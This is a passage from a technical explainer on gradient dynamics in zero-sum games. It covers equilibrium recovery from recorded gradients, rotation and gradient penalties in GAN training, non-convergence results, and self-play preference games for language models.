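Kim and Bailey's own solution is to replace the consecutive rounds with single rounds, each started from one of 2k random pairs of strategies. This works because each equation needs only one round of play, and the rounds can run in parallel. The rows are no longer powers of one matrix applied to one vector, and one round is too short for long steps to produce enormous strategies.

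The improvement is large. The table again shows average relative errors in x∗. The last column gives the condition number times the unit roundoff, as a check on the errors with long steps.

| k | Error, short steps | Error, coordination | Error, long steps | Condition number, long steps | Condition number × unit roundoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 28.5 | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
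| 5 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹² | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20 | 3.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁶ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

From k = 5 onwards, the long-step errors are within a factor of two of the predictions in the last column, so ordinary rounding accounts for the remaining error.

With short steps, each row is close to twice the pair of starting gradients. The recovery condition number is then at most roughly the payoff condition number times the condition number of the 2k by 2k matrix of random starting strategies. Their medians are about 3.7k and 7.4k respectively, so the product grows like k² rather than exponentially. At k = 500 the product is about 7 million, which suggests an error near 10⁻⁹.

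Kim and Bailey tested one game of that size with short steps and found an error of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is a few hundred times larger than the estimate, but a single game can easily have an unusually large condition number, and solving 1,000 equations adds rounding errors. At k = 100 the error was 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The version that uses only the length of the opponent's gradient had a much larger error, 0.03 at k = 500. Its rows contain the product AAᵀ, so its error depends on the square of the payoff matrix's condition number.

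An observer with fewer starts could play several rounds from each. *Does block size matter in randomized block Krylov low-rank approximation?* (2025) studies symmetric matrices applied repeatedly to a block of random starting vectors. Its lower bound on the smallest singular value falls exponentially with the number of powers taken from each start. This suggests that ten starts with four rounds each should be much safer than one start with forty rounds.

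### How to read the comparison with averaging

Kim and Bailey also compared their method with time averaging in 30 games with k = 7. They counted the rounds of alternating GDA until the average first came within a given relative error of the equilibrium.

| Relative error | Fewest rounds | Mean | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 133 | 1,856 | 11,056 |
| 1% | 802 | 3,225 | 11,254 |
| 0.1% | 2,524 | 19,812 | 243,743 |

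Half the games reached 0.1% within about 9,400 rounds, so one very slow game accounts for much of the last mean. The recovery method used 14 single rounds from different starts and had an average error of about 10⁻¹². Averaging had a mean error of 7 × 10⁻⁶ after ten minutes of computing, while solving the recovery system took a few thousandths of a second for k up to 20.

These results show that recovery can take far less computation than averaging when an observer can choose the starting strategies, but it may not be the best way to use the same gradients. Averaging is a slow baseline, and Kim and Bailey didn't compare their method with ordinary linear algebra applied to those gradients.

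The published labels for the largest and smallest errors after timed averaging are swapped, and the text gives the longest running time as 0.000446 seconds, while the table gives 0.00446. With many starts and short steps, the three versions of the method have the same errors in x∗ to every printed digit for each k up to 20. Three different linear systems would be very unlikely to produce such a match, so the results for the main version are safer to rely on than those for the other two.

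The determinant for short steps from a single start at k = 10 also differs between two tables, with 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in one and 2.15 × 10⁻¹³⁶ in the other. Both tables have about 10⁻⁸⁹ at k = 8, so the smaller number fits the trend.

Even a correct determinant is a poor measure of numerical reliability. The 40 by 40 matrix with 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a determinant of 10⁻⁴⁰ but a condition number of one. In the long-step runs, with a condition number of 10⁶⁷, a relative change of only 10⁻⁶⁷ would make the matrix singular, yet Kim and Bailey conclude from the huge determinants that those matrices aren't nearly singular.

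With one round from each start, the determinant doesn't depend on the step size. Adding multiples of some columns to others removes the step sizes from the matrix without changing its determinant. The determinant's absolute value is 4ᵏ times that of the determinant of the matrix of starting gradients. Yet the average determinants reported for k = 20 are 7 × 10²³ with short steps and 6 × 10¹⁰⁸ with long ones. The two experiments must therefore have differed in something else, perhaps the range of starting strategies or the scaling of the equations.

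### What the recorded gradients already reveal

Each recorded gradient is a vector of k numbers, but the recovery equation combines them into one. An observer who sees the y-player's strategies can get more from the same record. Because g = Ay + b, any k + 1 strategies that don't all lie in a common hyperplane determine A and b completely. There is no need to compute A, however. The observer can look for weights p₀, …, pₖ that satisfy

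p₀ + … + pₖ = 1 and p₀g₀ + … + pₖgₖ = 0.

The same weights give the equilibrium strategy, y∗ = p₀y₀ + … + pₖyₖ. In the one-number game, the gradient is 1 at y = 3 and 1.75 at y = 3.75, so the weights are 7/3 and −4/3, and y∗ = 7 − 5 = 2. The y-player's gradients at k + 1 suitable strategies of the x-player determine x∗ in the same way.

This method takes k + 1 points instead of 2k rounds and works at every step size. If the points come from a single run, they still depend on successive powers of the update matrix, so the system can be badly conditioned, but it involves only about half as many powers. If the starting strategies are well spread, the method needs no learning dynamics.

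Kim and Bailey's approach has a clearer advantage when the players keep their strategies private. An x-player that sees its own gradient but not y can't use these weights to find either equilibrium strategy. With Kim and Bailey's approach, it can still recover x∗ if the opponent reveals one number per round, the length of the opponent's gradient after each move.

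## Do these failures explain unstable adversarial networks and self-play?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as images. The discriminator gives each real or generated sample a score, which should be high for generated samples and low for real ones. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in 2014. Its payoff is the sum of two averages,

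average of f(D(generated)) + average of f(−D(real)), with f(t) = −ln(1 + e^(−t)),

where D is the discriminator's score. The generator minimises this payoff and the discriminator maximises it, so the generator's weights are the x-player's strategy and the discriminator's weights are the y-player's. If both networks are flexible enough, the game has an equilibrium where the generator reproduces the data distribution and every sample gets a score of zero.

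Near an equilibrium, the payoff is approximately quadratic in the weights, though not bilinear. The matrix of second derivatives taken once with respect to x and once with respect to y corresponds to A. The players rotate if this matrix is large compared with the curvature in each player's own weights.

### The Dirac-GAN

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* gives the smallest example, in which each player controls one number: x for the generator and y for the discriminator. All the real data sit at 0, the generator puts all its samples at x, and the discriminator gives a sample at s the score ys. The payoff is f(xy) + f(0). Near the equilibrium at x = y = 0 this is ½xy plus a constant, so σ = ½.

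Suppose the generator's samples are to the right of the data. The discriminator increases its slope y to give them higher scores, and this slope pushes the generator left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches 0, so the generator overshoots and the discriminator has to reverse.

One round of simultaneous GDA gives

x′ = x − ηy·f′(xy) and y′ = y + ηx·f′(xy).

The cross terms cancel as they did in the bilinear game, and the squared distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + η²f′(xy)² at each step. This holds even far from the equilibrium, where the payoff is no longer close to bilinear. Players who start very close to the equilibrium with η = 0.1 are about 3.5 times as far away after 1,000 steps.

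Alternating players cycle near the equilibrium if η is below 4. Many GAN recipes update the discriminator several times for each generator update. With n discriminator updates, the limit on η falls to 4/√n, or about 1.8 for n = 5, because the discriminator's moves add up to a single move n times as long.

### Penalties, noise and the spread of the data

Nothing in the Dirac-GAN rewards the discriminator for returning to a slope of zero. The paper therefore subtracts a penalty from the discriminator's payoff,

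R1 = (γ/2) × average of ‖∇D‖² over the real data,

where ∇D is the gradient of the score with respect to the sample. A second penalty, R2, does the same for generated samples. In the Dirac-GAN both equal ½γy², so either one gives the y-player curvature γ. This is the earlier case of curvature for one player only, and for γ below 1 simultaneous GDA converges when η < 4γ.

The table shows how the penalty's weight affects the linearised game. With very short steps, the distance from equilibrium eventually shrinks roughly as e^(−rt), where t is elapsed time and r is the decay rate.

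| Penalty weight γ | Limit on η, simultaneous GDA | Decay rate r | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None is stable | 0 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | No |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.025 | No |

At γ = 1 the rotation disappears, and players with η = 2 reach the equilibrium of the linearised game in two rounds. A much heavier penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator learns little from it.

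Spread-out data provide some of the same damping. If the real and generated samples both have variance s² around their centres, the discriminator's curvature near equilibrium is s²/2, and the step limit for small s is 2s². Adding random noise to every sample is an older way to stabilise GANs, and it works in this game for the same reason.

This helps with a disagreement about whether real GANs resemble the Dirac-GAN. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020) argue in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks by Solving Ordinary Differential Equations* that pure rotation doesn't apply to neural networks, because part of the discriminator's loss depends only on the real data and can supply curvature. In the Dirac-GAN that part is constant, since all the data sit at one point. Real images probably fall in between, because they vary a lot in some directions but hardly at all in the many directions that would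 turn them into noise, and there the damping is weak. With s = 0.01, the step limit in the one-dimensional game is only 0.0002.

For more general GANs, *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* proves that with R1 or R2, both simultaneous and alternating GDA converge when training starts near an equilibrium and the steps are small enough. The proof assumes the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In the paper's image experiments, GANs without a penalty soon suffered mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. With R1, training was stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

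### Looking for rotation in trained networks

Most of the direct evidence dates from 2017 to 2022. Mescheder and colleagues trained a small GAN, with four hidden layers of 16 units in each network, on eight narrow clusters of points arranged around a circle. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.01. With simultaneous updates, the generated points jumped from cluster to cluster and hadn't settled after 20,000 steps. Near the equilibrium, most eigenvalues of the linearised motion were very close to the imaginary axis, so the motion rotated strongly and was only weakly damped.

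Their remedy, consensus optimisation, makes both players also reduce the squared length of their joint gradient. This moved the eigenvalues away from the imaginary axis, and the same networks converged smoothly. In a bilinear game, consensus optimisation with penalty weight γ is identical to extragradient with a look-ahead of γ. The experiment therefore supports the rotation account but doesn't isolate the effect of rotation, because in a neural network the penalty changes more than the eigenvalues near one point.

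In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) looked for rotation in larger networks. They drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training and measured the angle between this line and the players' joint gradient. If the gradient simply points to the best weights, the cosine of the angle changes sign as the line passes through them. Rotation produces a bump in the cosine near that point.

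They found the bump with two common GAN losses on all three datasets: a mixture of two Gaussians, handwritten digits, and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The digits and photographs also showed a change of sign, so the players were both rotating and moving inward. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which agrees with the angles.

One of the two losses was WGAN-GP, which includes a penalty that pushes the length of ∇D towards one instead of zero. The Dirac-GAN does not converge with this penalty. In the trained networks, however, the eigenvalues under WGAN-GP lay further on the stable side than those under the standard loss. The Dirac-GAN is therefore a poor guide to which penalty will work in practice.

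Berard and colleagues also found that the generator usually finished at a saddle of its own loss, where it could have improved by moving alone. Such a point isn't a Nash equilibrium, but it can still attract both players. Take

f(x, y) = xy − 0.05x² − 0.15y².

With y fixed at zero, the x-player can lower its cost by moving in either direction. But when both players move, rotation transfers the x-player's error to the y-player, whose curvature damps it. Simultaneous GDA converges to (0, 0) if η is below about 0.21. Rotation helps stability in this game, since without the xy term the x-player would move away from zero.

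These measurements show that GAN training rotates near the points where it ends, but Berard and colleagues measured networks that had trained well, so the measurements don't establish that rotation causes failed runs. When they tried ordinary gradient descent on the Gaussian mixture, training was unstable, and they suggest rotation as the reason.

### Changing the step and the update rule

A better test of the step-size explanation keeps the game the same and follows its continuous motion more accurately. Qin and colleagues did this with Runge–Kutta methods, which combine several gradients in each step. The simplest one they used, Heun's method, takes a trial step of simultaneous GDA, averages the gradients at the start and end of that step, and then moves from the starting point along the average.

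Their toy game is equivalent to xy − 0.05y², for which simultaneous GDA converges only when η < 0.1. At η = 0.2, simultaneous GDA multiplies the distance from equilibrium by about 7 over 200 steps, while Heun's method reduces it to about 14% of its starting value. Heun's method still depends on the curvature to converge. In the game σxy, which lacks it, Heun's method multiplies the squared distance by 1 + a⁴/4 per step, where a = ησ, so the players spiral outward, though far more slowly than under simultaneous GDA.

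On CIFAR-10, simultaneous gradient steps became unstable at step sizes of 0.04 and above, but Heun's method and a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method didn't. The next table gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Adam is an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient using the gradient's recent size, and SN-GAN is a baseline that limits how steep the discriminator can be. All these runs used the larger of two network designs and lasted a million updates.

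| Method | Best FID | Final FID |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta | 11.85 | 12.50 |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta with Adam | 12.11 | 20.32 |
| SN-GAN | 15.97 | 23.98 |

The Runge–Kutta run kept nearly all its gains, whereas the same method with Adam lost them late in training. Each fourth-order step needs four gradients, but training took less than twice as long as usual.

Discretisation error is only part of the explanation. Qin and colleagues also penalised the discriminator by λ times the squared length of the generator's gradient, to stop that gradient from exploding. In a bilinear game this penalty gives the y-player curvature 2λσ², so it also damps rotation. The gap between simultaneous GDA and Heun's method narrowed with a heavier penalty. The comparison of the two methods at equal step size and penalty is still the best evidence here that the length of the step caused instability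 in a trained neural network.

*Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2022) compares three update rules on a GAN with one layer per player. The generator adds a vector to random noise, and the discriminator is a logistic classifier with 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. With η = 0.2 and the same starting point, simultaneous GDA spiralled outward, alternating GDA cycled and extragradient converged. All three rules approach the same continuous motion as the step size shrinks, so these differences come from the finite step size.

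Grimmer and colleagues then gave both players curvature α. As α increased, simultaneous GDA changed from diverging to following a stable cycle, which shrank until it vanished in a Hopf bifurcation somewhere between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6. The bilinear model predicts a much lower threshold of about 0.025 at η = 0.2, because the mixed derivatives give σ = ½ in every plane. Something besides rotation, such as other curvature in the loss or noise in the gradients, must have made this game less stable.

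### Does size make GANs unstable?

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* notes that convergence is hard to measure in high dimensions, because no metric reliably detects when training fails to converge. The best-known report of instability at scale is *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the BigGAN image generator. Settings that had been stable in smaller models led to sudden collapse in larger ones, and the researchers had to stop training early to keep a good model. The most informative statistics they tracked were the three largest singular values of each layer's weight matrix. In a few generator layers, these values grew throughout training and exploded when the model collapsed.

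BigGAN's singular values are those of one network's weights, while the ones that limit η are those of the payoff's mixed second derivatives. A larger weight matrix may increase those derivatives, but the two need not grow together, so BigGAN's result is not necessarily an example of the growth of ‖A‖ in large random games. BigGAN also increased its batch size along with its network size, so the collapse can't be attributed to the number of weights alone.

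Apparently no one has published a measurement of how a GAN's longest stable step changes when only the number of weights changes. The slowdown with dimension is just as uncertain. It depends on the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, and Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues because finding all of them would have taken too much computation. The random-matrix estimates also assume independent payoffs, whereas the mixed derivatives of a GAN all depend on the same weights and data.

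### What current systems use

Gradient penalties remain in use. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) presents R3GAN, an image generator with a modern architecture. Its loss is regularised with gradient penalties and is relativistic, meaning that it scores each generated sample relative to a real one. This loss has a proof of local convergence, and according to the paper it is stable enough for R3GAN to omit several tricks that earlier GANs needed.

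In the Dirac-GAN, the players rotate as before under the relativistic loss alone, because the difference between the two scores is xy − 0 and the payoff is therefore f(xy). The damping there has to come from the penalty.

*Temporal Difference Flows* (2025), a reinforcement-learning paper, follows the same recipe for its GAN baseline, with both R1 and R2. After trying several schedules, its researchers lowered the penalty weight steadily from 0.05 to 0.005 during training. In the Dirac-GAN, such a change would cut the longest stable step to a tenth, so a step that was stable early in training might be unstable by the end.

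Adversarial training also serves as a final stage for other generators. Diffusion models normally produce an image or video through many small denoising steps. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (2025) trains such a model against a discriminator to generate a video in one step. The training uses an approximation of R1. Without it, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to almost zero and the generator produced plates of flat colour.

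This is strong evidence that the penalty matters, but the failure without it doesn't look like the rotation in the Dirac-GAN. A discriminator loss near zero means the discriminator separates real from generated samples almost perfectly. In the Dirac-GAN that loss never falls below ln 2, about 0.69, because the discriminator always gives the real data a score of zero. The penalty may be preventing a different failure, in which the discriminator separates the samples so well that the generator gets no useful gradient.

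### Games with nowhere to settle

Mode collapse may also have a separate cause. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017) suggested in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* that the players get stuck at bad local equilibria, where the discriminator's score changes sharply around some real data points. They proposed a gradient penalty called DRAGAN and reported fewer collapses with it. We therefore can't tell from a penalty's success whether it damped rotation or removed bad equilibria.

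Other games have no local equilibrium to find. Hsieh and colleagues add a small term to the simplest bilinear game:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(½y² − ¼y⁴), with ε > 0.

The gradients vanish only at the origin, where the y-player is at a local minimum of its own payoff. In continuous time, the squared distance from the origin changes at a rate of 2ε(y² − y⁴). The average of this rate around a circle of radius r is ε(r² − ¾r⁴), which is positive when r² is below 4/3 and negative when it is above, so the players end up circling at a radius of about 1.15.

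A finite step changes the radius. For small η and ε, simultaneous GDA adds about ηr² to the squared distance per unit of time and extragradient subtracts the same amount, so the cycles have

r² = (4/3)(1 + η/ε) for simultaneous GDA

r² = (4/3)(1 − η/ε) for extragradient.

With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.005, the radii are about 1.41 and 0.82. When η is larger than ε, extragradient converges to the origin, the wrong answer for the y-player. When the steps shrink over time, η eventually falls far below ε and both rules approach the same cycle. Hsieh and colleagues prove a general version of this result that also covers optimistic GDA and the proximal-point method. Extragradient's advantage in bilinear games therefore may not carry over to games that are almost bilinear.

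Hsieh and colleagues' second example does have a stable solution, but an unstable cycle surrounds it and repels players who approach from outside. Adam and similar optimisers also fail on both examples. Hsieh and colleagues say they don't present such cycles as the main reason GAN training fails.

Noise creates another difficulty, because GANs estimate their gradients from small batches of data. Suppose extragradient players in the game σxy receive gradients with independent errors of variance s² in each coordinate. Each step shrinks the squared distance by about η²σ² of its value, while the noise adds about 2η²s². The two balance when the squared distance is

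2s²/σ²,

and the step size cancels out. Shorter steps slow the players down without bringing them any closer to equilibrium on average. If both players also have curvature μ, simultaneous GDA with short steps settles at a squared distance of about ηs²/μ, which does fall with η. This is another reason for a penalty to help in practice.

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, shows how general the problem of missing equilibria is. One of Letcher's zero-sum games is

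f(x, y) = xy − ½x² + ½y² + ¼x⁴ − ¼y⁴.

The gradients vanish only at the origin, where each player is at the worst point in its neighbourhood. In continuous time, r²/2 changes at a rate of r² − x⁴ − y⁴, where r is the distance from the origin. Since x⁴ + y⁴ lies between r⁴/2 and r⁴, the players move outward when r < 1 and inward when r > √2. They end up in the ring between these radii, which contains no resting point, so they keep circling.

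Letcher proves that many existing gradient methods, including extragradient, optimistic GDA and consensus optimisation, stay bounded in this game but fail to converge from almost every starting point if their steps are small enough. Letcher also uses a related game with zero-sum interactions to show that no method can guarantee convergence while stopping only where the gradients vanish and avoiding points where every player is at its worst. Letcher leaves open whether such failures to converge occur in GANs.

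A different obstacle can arise in games with many equilibria. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) construct a zero-sum game with a quadratic payoff in which each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Its first-order equilibria, where neither player can make a first-order gain through a small move alone, form a closed loop and one isolated point.

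When the equilibria form a loop, no continuous update rule can leave every equilibrium fixed and also bring all starting points close to the equilibria after enough rounds, whatever its step size. The loop can be shrunk to a point within the whole strategy space. If such a rule existed, applying it at every stage of the shrinking would give a way to shrink the loop while staying inside a thin region around the equilibria. This is impossible because the loop surrounds a hole in that region. The result rules out a uniform convergence guarantee for projected GDA, extragradient, optimistic GDA and momentum methods.

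This barrier doesn't apply to bilinear games, because their equilibria form a convex set, which can't contain a hole. It also doesn't apply to rules that are random or discontinuous, or that head for one chosen equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues prove that the barrier remains after small changes to the payoffs, so it doesn't depend on one exact choice of payoffs. But no one has shown that the equilibria of a GAN form such loops.

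### Self-play and changing payoffs

In self-play, a system learns by playing against copies of itself. The payoff depends on the players' policies, which choose actions in many successive situations, and is usually far from bilinear. Linear-quadratic games are among the simplest examples. The state changes linearly with the players' actions, each player's cost is quadratic, and a policy is a matrix that turns the state into an action. Even so, the total cost isn't quadratic in the policies, because their effects compound over time.

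Letcher cites two results on linear-quadratic games. Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues proved in 2019 that certain policy-optimisation methods reach a Nash equilibrium when the game is zero-sum. Eric Mazumdar and colleagues showed in 2020 that policy gradients are not guaranteed to converge across linear-quadratic games in general. Opposed interests are therefore not the only reason self-play can fail.

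The payoffs may also change during learning, for instance because the environment or another part of the system changes. *On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one player chooses x, the other chooses y₁ and y₂, and the payoff alternates each round between x(y₁ − y₂) and −x(y₁ − y₂). The equilibria are the same in every round.

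The reversal turns the sideways moves back on themselves. Let a be the effective step, here η√2. Over two rounds, simultaneous GDA multiplies the distance from equilibrium by 1 + a², and extragradient multiplies it by 1 − a² + a⁴. Optimistic GDA does worst because it assumes that the next gradient will resemble the last one, which now has the wrong sign. Its growth factor λ over two rounds is the larger root of

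λ² − (1 + 4a²)λ + a² = 0,

or about 1 + 3a² for small steps. The root is above one for every positive a, so no step size makes the rule converge. With a = 0.1, 100 rounds multiply the distance by about 0.61 for extragradient, 1.6 for simultaneous GDA and 4.4 for optimistic GDA. Alternating GDA with negative momentum also diverges in this game at every step size.

Extragradient succeeds because it computes both gradients from the current payoff. The paper proves that extragradient converges in any game that repeats a fixed cycle of payoff matrices with a common equilibrium, if η is below one over their largest singular value. But a reversal in every round is an extreme case. When the payoffs settle quickly enough that the total of their remaining changes is finite, all three of the paper's rules converge.

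### Language models as players

Developers often train language models on comparisons, in which a judge (a person or another model) picks the better of two responses. One can treat this as a zero-sum game between two language models, an approach sometimes called Nash learning from human feedback. Each model's payoff is the probability that the judge prefers its response, minus ½. In self-play, both players are copies of the same model.

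The game matters most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose judges prefer response 1 to response 2, response 2 to response 3, and response 3 to response 1, each 80% of the time. No single score per response can represent these preferences. The game is rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of ±0.3, and at equilibrium each response has probability ⅓. If both copies update simultaneously with multiplicative weights, small deviations in the log-probabilities rotate with σ = 0.3/√3 ≈ 0.17 and spiral outward at every step size.

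Training of this kind usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, equal to τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. If the reference gives all three responses the same probability, the penalty adds curvature τ for both players, and nearby starts converge when

η < 2τ/(τ² + 0.03).

The limit is about 0.07 for τ = 0.001, 0.66 for τ = 0.01 and 5 for τ = 0.1. So a penalty meant to keep the model close to its reference can also stop it from cycling.

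If the reference isn't already at equilibrium, the penalty pulls the solution away from equilibrium and towards the reference. The players can correct this by solving the penalised game, making the solution their new reference and repeating. This is a version of the proximal-point method with step size 1/τ, so a weaker penalty means fewer repetitions but a harder game to solve each time.

This calculation gives each response its own adjustable probability. A language model has too many possible responses for that, and a gradient step on its weights changes the probabilities of many responses at once. The gains that Li and Huang measured in matrix games also may not transfer to language models, since their largest games had only 50 actions per player.
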